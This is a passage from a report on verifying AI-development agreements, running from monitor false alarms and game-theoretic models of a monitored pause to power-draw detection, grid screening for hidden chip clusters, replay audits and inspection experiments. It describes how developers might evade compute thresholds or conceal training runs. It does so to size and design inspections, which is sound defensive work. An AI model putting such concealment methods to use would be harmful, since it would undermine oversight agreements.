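People still have to check the jobs an automated monitor flags, and Jin and colleagues find that when reviewers are scarce, the monitor's false positive rate matters as much as its detection rate. Suppose a monitor screens 1,000 computing jobs a month, one of which belongs to a prohibited run. It has a 90% chance of flagging that job and a 2% chance of flagging each permitted job, so it raises about 21 flags a month. If staff can review only ten of these, chosen at random, they have a 43% chance of finding the run. A monitor that never missed a prohibited job would raise that chance only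 to 48%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 83%.

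## Calibrated models: how much monitoring an AI agreement would need

An agreement to pause AI development needs enough monitoring to deter a secret advance, but each side will pay for it only while the agreement is still worth having. In most of the games so far, the number of inspections was fixed and the problem was when to use them. Gan, cited earlier for payoffs in which the penalty grows with the stakes, calculates how much monitoring to buy.

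### Two countries and a pause

In the model, two countries have paused frontier development, with one six months ahead. If either secretly resumes, the other has the same chance of detecting it each month. This works like random inspections at constant odds, where a violator can't use the time since the last inspection to predict the next one. Detection helps only if it comes within the response window, the period in which the other country can still recover its position by restarting its own programme.

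Each country can end up in one of four situations:

| Situation | Payoff | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries stay paused | C | 2.5 |
| It advances and the rival doesn't respond in time | T | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | R | 1.0 |
| It stays paused while the rival advances | S | 0.6 |

The values come from simpler assumptions. A country values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4, and it gets half the control value if both countries pause or both develop. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys both survival and control is 10% if neither develops, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a successful breakout, in which one develops while the other pauses, is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that develops.

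A country that breaks out gets T if it escapes detection for long enough and R if it doesn't. With a chance of escape e, the breakout is worth e × T + (1 − e) × R on average. This equals C when

e = (C − R)/(T − R) = 1.5/2.2 = 0.68.

Monitoring therefore has to catch a breakout 32% of the time. If findings arrive at a rate of f a month and the window lasts w months, the chance of escape is e^(−f × w), where e is now the base of natural logarithms. Taking logarithms gives the rate needed:

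f = ln((T − R)/(C − R))/w.

Gan calls the logarithm the breakout temptation. Here it is 0.383, and dividing it by the 12-month window at the start of the pause gives a rate of 0.0319 detections a month. At that rate, a secret programme would run for 31 months on average before anyone found it.

If a single inspection could reveal a secret advance anywhere in the country, about one every two and a half years would be enough, which is surprisingly few. Real inspections cover much less. If the programme could be at any one of fifty sites and each visit covered one of them, inspecting every site at that rate would take about 19 visits a year.

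### Deterring a breakout and detecting one

At the lowest inspection rate that deters a breakout, an attempt would still succeed 68% of the time. That rate is enough because the country would gain only 0.7 by succeeding and would lose 1.5 if caught.

That is little comfort if the government's payoffs differ from those the inspectors assumed, or if it doesn't weigh them this way. To limit the chance of a successful breakout to 10%, the parties would need 0.192 findings a month, six times as many. In the baseline, monitoring costs each country 27 times the monthly rate, so this would cost each country 5.2, while the gain from pausing instead of racing (C − R) is only 1.5.

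The highest detection rate that either country would accept is 0.0556 findings a month, which gives a 49% chance of catching a breakout within a year. That is high enough to deter a breakout but not to be reasonably sure of detecting one. Even the rate needed for deterrence uses up more than half of the countries' gain from the pause.

Affordable deterrence also doesn't guarantee that the pause will hold. If each country expects the other to race, both will race, however much they have spent on monitoring.

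### What higher stakes do to the budget

With these payoffs, the penalty ratio b is (C − R)/(T − C), or about 2.1, and the breakout temptation is ln(1 + 1/b). The required chance of detection is 1/(1 + b), as in the one-month game, but the inspector now has a year to reach it.

As strategic control becomes more valuable, b falls, so more monitoring is needed. The first row below is Gan's baseline. The other rows are new calculations for this report that use the paper's formulas and change only the value of control. Their last dates are interpolated from the paper's response windows.

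| Value of control | Breakout temptation | Detection needed | Findings a month needed at the start | Most each side would pay for | Last month in which the pause holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.383 | 32% | 0.032 | 0.056 | 18.9 |
| 8 | 0.693 | 50% | 0.058 | 0.078 | about 11 |
| 16 | 0.910 | 60% | 0.076 | 0.122 | about 17 |
| 32 | 1.045 | 65% | 0.087 | 0.211 | about 28 |

Doubling the value of control from 4 to 8 raises the monitoring needed by 81%, so this value affects the size of the budget even when it doesn't affect the timing of inspections. Each further doubling adds less, and because b never falls below about 0.43, the detection needed never exceeds 70%.

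Higher stakes also make each side willing to pay more for monitoring, since a pause protects its half of a larger prize. As the stakes rise, the need for monitoring at first grows faster than the willingness to pay for it, which makes the pause harder to sustain. At still higher stakes, the willingness to pay catches up. In this calibration, the agreement is most fragile at intermediate stakes, when the value of control is around 8. This result depends on both sides believing that the pause would preserve their shares.

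With a fixed penalty, the detection needed has no such ceiling. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, applies the same rule to an operator who hides chips behind other electricity users, and concludes that inspectors should aim for a higher chance of detection when a frontier model would be worth more to the evader. Aiming for 95% instead of 90% takes about 1.25 times as many inspections, and going on to 99% takes about 1.4 times as many again. A 90% chance deters anyone whose gain is less than nine times the penalty, and a 99% chance raises that limit to 99 times the penalty. Going from 90% to 99% therefore takes less than twice as many inspections and can deter evaders with eleven times as much to gain.

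Both results follow from ln(1 + 1/b). Doubling the reward nearly doubles the monitoring needed when the reward is small compared with the penalty, but adds only 27% when the reward is already ten times the penalty. Under a fixed penalty, misjudging a run's value by a given factor therefore changes the monitoring needed by a smaller percentage when the run is very valuable.

### Why a pause gets harder to monitor

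During the pause, both countries stop advancing their models but keep acquiring chips. In the baseline, computing capacity doubles every six months. Because research has diminishing returns, this doubles each country's research capacity only every twelve months. A secret programme that starts later therefore moves faster from the start, although the capability gap between the countries hasn't changed.

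At the start of the pause, the country behind would need 12 months to catch up with its frozen rival. After one year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. The time falls by less than half each year because much of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and extra chips don't speed that up. The required chance of detection stays at 32%, but inspectors have less time to achieve it, so the required rate rises from 0.032 findings a month at the start to 0.054 after 18 months and 0.067 after two years.

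The countries won't accept a monitoring level above 0.056, and the level needed to deter a breakout passes that at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter a breakout after that, but the monitoring would be so burdensome that both countries would prefer to race. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has proposed a pause between the United States and China from 2035 to 2040. Gan treats the model as a test that such a plan would have to pass. With the baseline numbers, the plan would fail in its second year.

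Small changes move the date the pause ends a good deal. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to month 31.8, while doubling it makes the pause unworkable from the first day. The pause holds only until month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart after a finding, or if computing capacity doubles every three months instead of six. Also committing both countries to equal safety research would make the pause safer and so more valuable, extending it to about month 25.

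Limits on new chips would help too, because the response window shrinks only as fast as computing capacity grows. A pause that covered training runs but did not limit chip purchases would require more and more spending on inspection.

### Why equals are harder to deter

A lead gives the leader time to respond, since a secret programme has to close the gap first. A follower with little computing capacity relies on the leader's ideas, and it slows down as it catches up because fewer of them are left to absorb. A follower with as much capacity as the leader doesn't slow down like this. If it starts six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes 2.7 times as much monitoring. The two countries would never agree to pay for that much monitoring at the baseline cost, but at half the cost they could at least begin an agreement.

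If the countries are also equal in capability, either one gets ahead as soon as it cheats. No amount of monitoring can stop that, so the result depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. The pause can hold until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes the equivalent of twelve months of full-speed progress, but it can't hold at all if six months is enough.

Unequal stakes can also shorten the pause. If both sides expect that a race would leave the leader with 55% of the control instead of half, the follower gains less from the pause and has more reason to break out. The last workable date then moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8. Negotiators might therefore have to worry most about the country that expects to lose the race.

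### How much rests on assumption

These dates rest on assumed inputs and are not forecasts. Gan says no evidence guides the values given to survival and control, and the chances of catastrophe, the cost of monitoring and the leader's own 12-month response window are also illustrative. The follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are judgments by the AI Futures Project, and the large role of spreading ideas is inferred from them, not measured. The model also assumes that every finding is true, which removes the false alarms that were a major problem in the previous section.

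The model counts overtaking the paused leader as decisive. In the baseline, though, even a leader that stayed paused for the full 36 months would later regain its lead and still be first to build AI that outperforms top human experts. Overtaking is therefore dangerous only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country can use it to disable the other's programme.

The underlying simulation puts the chance that a race ends in catastrophe at 80%, much higher than the agreement game does. At 80%, the leader would rather stay paused than answer a breakout with a race. The follower can foresee this, so the leader's threat to race is not believable until six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. The pause then works from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

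A simpler model leads to nearly the opposite conclusion. It comes from Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, the last of three reports on a proposed security processor that would let AI chips prove what they had been used for. They set the value of cooperating at 1, and let U be the value of winning a race, D the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and W the chance that whoever cheats first goes on to win. Losing is worth nothing. Cheating doesn't pay if

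U × (1 − D) × W < 1.

With U = 1.5 and D = 0.1, the agreement is stable as long as W is below 0.74. Fast detection keeps W close to one half, because the other side can respond before it falls far behind. In this model, a more dangerous race makes cheating less attractive. If D is above 1 − 1/U (one third when U is 1.5), neither side would cheat even if it were certain to win.

The two models disagree because Aarne and Petrie assume that the other side always races once it discovers a breakout, while the first model lets it decide not to. Allowing that choice seems more realistic when both governments believe a race would probably kill them. A country that relies on the danger of a race to deter its rival from cheating should therefore ask whether it would join that race itself.

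Aarne and Petrie note that their result is very sensitive to U. At U = 2, the limit on W falls from 0.74 to 0.56, which leaves a cheat almost no room for a head start. Above about 2.2, even instant detection wouldn't sustain the agreement, because each side would prefer an even race. This can't happen in the first model, where cooperation always preserves half of the control and so becomes more valuable as the prize grows. Whether an agreement can survive very high stakes therefore depends on its terms for sharing the eventual benefits, and monitoring can't make up for poor terms.

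### Cloud providers and thresholds in FLOP

If a developer rents chips from a cloud provider, the provider could act as an inspector. In 2025, RAND published a game-theoretic study of how cloud providers could detect large training runs. A provider keeps continuous records of every customer, so it doesn't have to spread a limited number of inspections over the year, but it has difficulty telling what a customer is doing.

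*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of twenty ways to monitor or control AI chips, describes the study's main proposals. One is to measure how many of a chip's instructions are multiply-accumulate operations, which make up most AI work. The study also recommends that providers combine such measurements with know-your-customer checks to verify who is renting the chips and why. These checks don't depend on a FLOP threshold, so a customer can't avoid them by staying below one.

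That advantage matters because developers can easily plan around FLOP thresholds. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer could split a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP equally among six providers, and each would see only about 8 × 10²⁴. Ansari lists other ways around a threshold, such as fine-tuning an existing model, transferring abilities from a larger model to a smaller one, or using more computation for running the model instead of training it.

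Technical work since then gives some grounds for optimism about split runs. Seferis and Fist (2025), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, propose a detection method for cloud providers and find that it works against a range of evasion strategies. But *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out that this defence depends on each provider recognising training on its own chips, and fails if customers can disguise it. The disguise has a physical limit, because the step in training that works out how to adjust the model takes about twice as many operations as running the model, and so uses more energy.

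Classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy, according to Ansari, but on data from users who weren't trying to hide anything. When that review appeared in April 2026, nobody had systematically tested them against deliberate evasion. Their accuracy is weak evidence that they would deter covert training, because customers planning to hide a run will have studied the classifier.

Distributed training has also weakened thresholds based on cluster size. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, warns that developers could spread a frontier run over separate groups of chips to avoid registration. MIRI's draft treaty therefore limits the memory of an unregistered cluster as well as its computing capacity. Parshall explains that each group has to hold a full copy of the model, so a memory limit forces the evader to train a smaller model for longer,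 which takes more computation.

The law has changed less than the technology. A 2023 US order required cloud providers to verify foreign customers and report large training runs, but the government revoked it in January 2025. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that both the Biden and Trump administrations have proposed know-your-customer rules. It also describes how Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. This came to light only because Reuters journalists read Chinese procurement documents.

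The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, calls the cloud a largely unregulated channel. Among other examples, it cites a Shanghai start-up that trained AI systems on about 2,300 advanced Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre. An inspector who visited only sites in China would not have found the chips.

The number of parties to monitor may also grow. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma 2026), a later RAND study, models what happens after someone demonstrates a dangerous capability. The cost of reproducing it falls as chips and methods improve, so more actors find it worth acquiring. A budget designed for two governments or five frontier developers would then have to pay for monitoring many smaller actors, and a FLOP threshold that once covered every relevant actor would cover fewer each year.

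## Measurement and simulation: what inspections can detect, and how many are needed

The calculations so far assumed a detection probability, usually 1 and sometimes 1/2. Researchers have begun to estimate it, and most of the figures in this section date from October and November 2026. Their findings depend on whether the inspector knows where the chips are.

### How training shows in a data centre's power draw

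When thousands of chips train a model together, they repeat the same two stages about once a second. They first calculate how to adjust the model, which takes a lot of power, and then exchange their results, which takes less. As a result, the building's power draw rises and falls regularly. Chips that answer customers' queries don't produce this pattern, because the system keeps regrouping requests as they arrive. An inspector could therefore tell the two apart with a meter on the building's supply cable, without having to trust the developer's chips, software or staff.

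Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested this idea on simulated power readings. The beat drifts when chips overheat or network links slow down. A test that looks for one fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady beat but only 23% with a moderate drift. Kimpson and colleagues instead used a method from sonar that follows a slowly moving frequency. It detected at least 96% of runs whose operator made no attempt to hide them, using five minutes of readings and with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A modest meter is enough, provided it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second.

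A day has 288 five-minute windows, so at a false-alarm rate of 1% per window, a compliant data centre would set off nearly three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from successive windows into one verdict on the run, and set the threshold so that only about one compliant data centre in a thousand would trigger an alarm. They tried eight ways of concealing a run. The strongest hid training in up to 73% of single windows, but the combined test detected 44% of these runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day.

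If an inspector could count on an 87% chance of detection, a penalty of only 0.15 times the reward would deter a run. Concealment is also expensive. In a small-scale experiment, the strongest concealment method needed 93% more computation to train an equally good model. For the run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 30,000 chips, that would require about 28,000 extra chips, which would cost nearly a billion dollars.

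Kimpson and colleagues simulated 200 runs with the strongest concealment, and 25 of them left so little evidence that the test would never flag them, however long the monitoring lasted. A second day of readings therefore doesn't raise the detection rate to 98%, as it would if each day were an independent chance to detect the run. Whether a run escaped depended partly on its settings, so a developer that could rehearse against a copy of the detector might find settings that evade it.

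The simulation can show how well the method finds a pattern in simulated data, but not whether real data centres produce that pattern. The simulated training follows published measurements. Kimpson and colleagues constructed the simulated customer queries themselves and haven't checked them against real readings, and the false-alarm rate depends heavily on them. Some legitimate work, such as processing queries in large batches, may have a beat much like that of training. An agreement may also permit small training runs, which certainly have one. The simulation omits equipment that fully smooths a building's power draw, although some data centres may install it to protect the grid.

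### Measurements on a real chip

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) adds real measurements, but from a single Nvidia H200. Kimpson clamped a sensor around the chip's supply cable and recorded 23.4 hours of current. His monitor learns only from recordings of permitted work and flags anything different, which suits an inspector who can't foresee every disguise. Two earlier studies that Kimpson summarises trained classifiers on examples of both permitted work and training. They reached 97% and 98% accuracy, but their detection rate fell as low as 43% against some disguises missing from those examples.

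Kimpson's monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, separate monitors on 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but an inspector would still have to combine readings from many sensors before sending anyone to look.

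The monitor also depends on the quality of its recordings. When Kimpson left some of the permitted work out of one part of them, the monitor missed all 188 episodes without indicating a fault. An inspector can test for this by running a known training job and checking that the monitor flags it, though this test doesn't expose every fault. The working monitor flagged every reading from such a job, compared with 0.17% for the faulty one. Site visits therefore remain useful even where sensors run permanently, because someone has to check that the sensors are in place and that the alarm works.

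### What power can't show

Power readings indicate the kind of computation better than the amount, which matters when a developer declares a run but understates its size. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked how much hidden computation one could rule out from a perfect measurement of total energy use. The energy needed for one operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's settings, so the same total energy use can correspond to very different amounts of computation.

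On Nvidia's A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues found that in the worst case the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. The true limit may be lower than this upper bound, but they also worked out a schedule that would hide at least 41%. With all the additional checks they considered, such as re-running the declared work under observation, the upper bound falls to 5.9%.

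How much computation that leaves for a covert run depends on the size of the site. If the same percentage holds for H100s, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, 5.9% of the capacity of a data centre with 100,000 of them would be enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about six and a half months. At a site as large as Colossus 2, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, the same run would take 13 days. An agreement that tolerated a fixed percentage of unexplained computation would therefore be far too lenient with the largest sites.

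### Finding small clusters through the electricity grid

A meter at a known data centre can't detect a run somewhere else. Parshall studied how inspectors in the United States could find hidden clusters of 16 to 2,048 H100s through the electricity grid. The lower end of that range matches the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, which would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unregistered.

A 16-chip cluster and its cooling draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as some twenty American households. That load would stand out on a residential meter. It would also stand out on a business meter of its own, because most businesses use much more power by day than by night. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a load as steady as a cluster's. Utilities already look for smaller loads. Sacramento's utility gave police the names of customers who averaged more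 than 3.8 kilowatts, as possible cannabis growers. In British Columbia, BC Hydro cut electricity theft by more than 80% with smart meters and, towards the end, sensors on its power lines.

A cluster that shares a meter with a larger business is harder to find. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much power as the cluster, since otherwise the extra load would be noticeable. About 235,000 American sites are large enough to host 16 chips this way, and the inspector has to visit some of them at random. But a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 131 such clusters to finish within two years, and finding one is enough to expose the run.

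Let N be the number of possible hosts, S the number of clusters and k the number of visits in two years. Each cluster escapes with probability 1 − k/N, so all of them escape with probability of about (1 − k/N)^S. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this has to equal 0.05, which gives

k/N = 1 − 0.05^(1/131) = 2.26%.

That comes to about 5,300 visits in two years, or 2,649 a year. In the table, the counts for 95% detection are Parshall's. The other two columns apply the same formula to the lowest detection rate that deters a developer, 1/(1 + b), where b is the penalty ratio.

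| Size of the run | 16-chip clusters needed | Visits a year for 95% detection | Visits a year for 50% (deters at b = 1) | Visits a year for 10% (deters at b = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | 62 | 9 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2,649 | 620 | 94 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,112 | 6,080 | 950 |

Larger runs are easier to find because they need more clusters. Looking for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 9% as many inspections as the 30,273 that OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, carried out in the 2025 fiscal year. Looking for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 80% as many. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but OSHA's total is a political choice. The administration's 2026 budget proposal planned for only 24,929 inspections, according to the trade magazine ISHN.

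This table fits Parshall's advice to aim for a higher detection rate when a model would be worth more. If the penalty stays at nine times the original reward while the reward rises tenfold, the inspector needs about 670 visits a year instead of 94 to deter a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The choice of sites doesn't change, since the inspector draws from the same list of hosts whatever the model is worth.

An inspection rate that only just deters would let most attempts succeed, as in Gan's model of a pause. At 94 visits a year, nine out of ten developers who tried a run anyway would not be caught, so Parshall's 95% better suits an inspector who doesn't know the penalty ratio.

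Two problems from the theory almost disappear when a run is spread across many small clusters. A developer with a single site could improve its chance of escape by using more chips and finishing sooner. With many small clusters, finishing in half the time takes twice as many clusters, so the number of visits needed per year stays nearly the same. Parshall's two years is the longest run worth starting under a treaty that slows research; at today's rate of progress, it would be about four and a half months. The developer also can't wait for the inspection budget to run out, because it sees only the visits to its own hosts, and if every visit to a host succeeds, the first visit it sees will expose the run.

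### When a visit fails

That "if" matters a good deal. The counts in the table assume that every visit to the right building finds the cluster. Inspectors might fail to recognise the machines, or the developer might switch them off or move them in time. Parshall works out what happens if visits succeed less often:

| Size of the run | Every visit succeeds | 75% succeed | 50% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
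| 10²⁷ FLOP | 267 | 356 | 534 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2,649 | 3,532 | 5,297 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 24,112 | 32,149 | 48,224 |

Halving the success rate doubles the number of visits needed, as long as the run has enough clusters. As with repeated visits to one site, this estimate is optimistic if misses are correlated. The same people would probably disguise all 131 clusters similarly. Parshall measured nothing that would settle the success rate, and presents 75% and 50% only as examples.

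The screening that comes before the visits can also fail. It assumes that a cluster can hide only in a building that uses at least five times as much power as the cluster, so the inspector should notice every cluster in a smaller building. Parshall tested a simple version of this screening by adding a cluster's load to records from 804 real meters and looking for a lasting rise in monthly use. The test missed between 17% and 26% of the clusters it should have noticed. To cover those, an inspector looking for 16-chip clusters would need 1.9 times as many visits. If only half of the visits then succeeded, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would require about 10,000 visits a year.

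The inspector won't usually know the size of the clusters either. Larger ones are easier to find because fewer businesses could hide them. Inspecting for a single cluster of 2,048 chips takes only 329 visits a year. But an inspector who has to cover all sizes at once, including small clusters inside very large hosts, needs 804 visits a year for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, 6,748 for 10²⁶ and 39,966 for 10²⁵.

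More sensitive monitoring of the grid could shorten the list of hosts, but false alarms are a serious obstacle. Parshall added the power use of real training jobs to recordings from real power lines. The detector found the job in every hour on some lines but could not distinguish it from the background on others. It was set to raise about one false alarm a day on each line, so a national system covering the roughly 200,000 such lines in the United States would raise about six million false alarms a month.

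The method also requires grid data that the inspector can trust. That is a reasonable assumption when a government is looking for a private company's clusters on its own territory, but much less so when the clusters are in a rival state, whose government might be helping to hide them. Parshall leaves out clusters that generate their own power. Finding one cluster also may not stop the run at once. The inspection counts for deterrence assume that the developer loses the whole reward, so investigators would have to trace the other 130 clusters before the model was finished.

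### Re-running a sample of stored records

At a known site, the inspector can instead let the developer work undisturbed and check a sample of the work later. The difficulty is to stop the developer from rewriting its records once it knows which ones the inspector wants. A cryptographic hash solves this. It is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. The procedure has four steps:

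1. During training, the developer regularly saves the complete state of the run and computes a hash for every training step.
2. When the run is over, it hands over the hashes. They commit it to its records without revealing what the records contain.
3. Only then do the two sides draw a random sample of steps.
4. For each sampled step, the auditor loads the last saved state, repeats the calculation from there and compares the result with the record.

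Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, built a system of this kind for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. In their commercial setting, a client pays another company to do the fine-tuning and wants to know that the company did it as agreed.

If the run has 200 steps, k of them false, and the auditor checks 10 at random, the probability that the auditor misses every false step is C(200 − k, 10)/C(200, 10). This is the formula for a run of k months under unseen inspections, with steps in place of months. The first three rows of the table use Xia and colleagues' detection rates and penalty ratios, and the last row extends them.

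| False steps out of 200 | Chance of detection with 10 checks | Penalty ratio needed to deter | Checks needed for 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 19 | 180 |
| 5 | 22.8% | 3.38 | 74 |
| 10 | 40.9% | 1.45 | 41 |
| 20 | 66% | 0.51 | 21 |

A single false step is very hard to catch, but it could do little harm, because a covert training run needs a lot of machine time. A developer that spent a tenth of its declared time on something else would have to falsify about 20 of the 200 steps, and a penalty of about half the reward would then be enough to deter it.

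This works only if the covert run displaces declared work. ReplayAudit checks that declared training happened as described, and it would not detect a second run on chips missing from the records. Detecting such a run requires records that account for all of the data centre's chips all of the time.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a system for rival states, proposes simple devices on a data centre's network cables that would hash all the traffic. The inspector would receive only the hashes, but could later require the developer to feed random samples of the traffic into an isolated facility, which would report only the agreed findings. The draft also notes that a record that fails to match may point to cheating, but may also come from a hardware fault or a bug. Detection deters less if a violator can blame a fault, but the agreement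 won't last long if the inspector treats every fault as cheating. The two sides would therefore need to agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a less demanding scheme for AI companies that have agreed to slow down. Each company would log all its computing work and publish a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe about 30 projects from the category that it says doesn't advance its models' capabilities, drawn at random in proportion to the computation they use. An outside auditor would verify the whole disclosure. If a prohibited project took up 1% of the computation in that category, it would have a 26% chance of appearing in any one disclosure and a 98% chance of appearing at least once in six months. The auditor would still have to recognise it from the company's own description.

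### How a check of records differs from a visit

For a site visit, the inspector has to arrive at the right time, or at least before the traces disappear. With sealed records, as with the January draw from the previous year's months, the developer learns what the inspector will check only after deciding whether to cheat. The inspector therefore has no reason to keep its timetable secret or to hold checks back for the end of the year.

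The budgets also differ. A treaty may allow three visits, each of which leaves fewer for later, whereas a budget for re-running records is an amount of machine time. Re-running 5% of a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would keep 30,000 chips busy for about five days. That is a lot of computation, but the inspector can buy more if the first results look odd, and this year's checks don't use up next year's budget.

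The main disadvantage is delay. The model already exists by the time the auditor draws a sample, and the penalty has to be heavier if the developer can keep a copy.

Xia and colleagues measured audit times on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Checking 37 of 100 steps took a median of 265 seconds, compared with 766 seconds for all 100. They also tested directing most of the checks at steps whose records looked unusual. With the number of checks set for a 90% chance of picking a false step, this reduced the audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with one kind of falsification, but increased it by 38% with another kind. The developer supplies the records and has an incentive to make false steps look ordinary, so purely random sampling is probably safer against a developer that is trying to deceive.

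Keeping the records may be a greater burden than checking them. An exact comparison requires slower settings during training, and for a model with 7 billion parameters the whole procedure added between 13% and 50% to the training time. The developer bears this delay whether or not anyone audits the run. The target for the draft system for rival states is a total cost below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. Added training time isn't quite the same measure as total cost, but a 50% increase in training time would reduce a developer's output by a third, which the developer would hardly accept as a minor inconvenience.

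### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Detection probability | Cost per check | What the developer sees | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter on a building | At least 96% of unconcealed runs; at least 87% over a day under the strongest concealment tested (simulated) | Small once the meter is in place | The meter, but not the analysis | Minutes to a day |
| Current sensor on a chip | 188 of 188 hidden episodes (measured on one chip) | One sensor per chip, plus many false alarms | The sensor, but not the analysis | Seconds |
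| Random visits to possible hosts | 95% over two years with 267 to 24,112 visits a year, if every visit succeeds | A visit by trained inspectors | Visits to its own hosts | Months |
| Re-running 10 of 200 steps | 5% to 41% with 1 to 10 false steps | Machine time, plus 13% to 50% longer training | The draw, once the records are sealed | Until after the run |

Ranking the methods by the second column would be misleading because the probabilities measure different things. The meter is used to detect whether a building is training anything at all, while re-running records checks whether particular work was what the developer said it was. A data centre that is allowed to train small models but not large ones would need both.

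Random visits tend to find a run sooner than the two-year target suggests. At a rate that gives a 95% chance of finding a run within two years, the inspector has a 50% chance of finding it within about five and a half months, when the developer has done less than a quarter of the work.

The table gives no detection probability for an ordinary site visit to a declared data centre, although most of the theory is about such visits. The nearest substitute is a visit in which inspectors attach a meter for a day. Suppose this finds 87% of runs. With three visible visits in twelve months and a penalty nine times the reward, the developer's expected gain would be 0.087r, compared with 0.066r if visits never failed. The difference is small, but the inspector could avoid most of the scheduling problem by leaving the meter in place. It could then keep its few visits for testing meters, following up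 alarms and checking sites without meters.

None of this is ready for use in a treaty. Kimpson and colleagues plan to test their method on a real installation with many chips, but they don't yet have the hardware. Xia and colleagues have replayed 2,100 training steps exactly, on models of up to 14 billion parameters, but only for fine-tuning and with matching hardware and software. Their auditor drew its own random sample, but a treaty would need a source of randomness that both sides trust. Xia and colleagues calculated the penalties needed for deterrence but did not test whether such penalties deter anyone. For the grid, Parshall estimates that keeping a national system to one false alarm a month would require a false-alarm rate roughly ten million times lower than the tested detector's, which is too low for researchers to check directly.

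## Experiments and field studies: how people and firms respond to random inspection

The penalty ratios calculated so far deter a developer only if it correctly weighs the odds of an inspection against the penalty. Nobody has tested whether AI developers do this, but researchers have tested people playing for money in a laboratory, and regulators have let economists randomise real audits and inspections.

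### The penalty paradox

In the one-month game, raising the developer's penalty from 4 to 9 halved the number of inspections and left the violation rate at one month in ten. The political scientist George Tsebelis made this paradox well known. In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) compares a person without an umbrella deciding whether to go out to a driver in a hurry deciding whether to speed. The police react to what drivers do, but the weather doesn't react to whether the person goes out. Tsebelis calls treating the police like the weather the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy". If each side would do worse by being predictable, a change in one side's payoffs alters the other side's behaviour, so a heavier fine leads to fewer patrols and just as much speeding. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this the strategic incentive effect.

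*Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990) included replies from two critics. William Bianco thought the game should be repeated, and Peter Ordeshook thought it needed more than two players. Bianco's point matters for AI, because an inspector who will face the same developer next year has a reason to keep inspecting even when it expects to find nothing. Tsebelis answered in *Penalty and Crime* (1993) with two richer models, one where each side lacks some information about the other and one where both have more options. Penalties still affected only the police. But the paradox disappears if the inspector can bind itself to a schedule, as Maschler's inspector did. If it can't, it matters whether real people behave as these models predict.

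### Thieves and inspectors in the laboratory

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, had 196 people play an inspection game for real money at the University of Leipzig. In each round, a computer put them into groups of four, with two people who could steal from each other and an inspector for each. A thief gained 5 points from a theft, and the victim lost 10. Inspecting cost an inspector 5 points, and finding a theft earned 10.

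A thief who was caught kept the 5 points but paid a fine of 6 in one half of the game and 25 in the other, for a net loss of 1 or 20. Dividing that loss by the 5-point gain gives a penalty ratio b of 0.2 or 4. Inspectors should then look 1/(1 + b) of the time, which is 83% under the low fine and 20% under the high one. The theft rate should be 50% under both fines, because at that rate inspectors do equally well on average whether or not they look.

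Everyone played 15 rounds with each fine. The first experiment began with the low fine and the second with the high one, to separate the effect of the fine from the effect of practice. The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the averages for the 15 rounds.

| Experiment and fine | Thefts predicted | Thefts observed | Inspections predicted | Inspections observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, low fine | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
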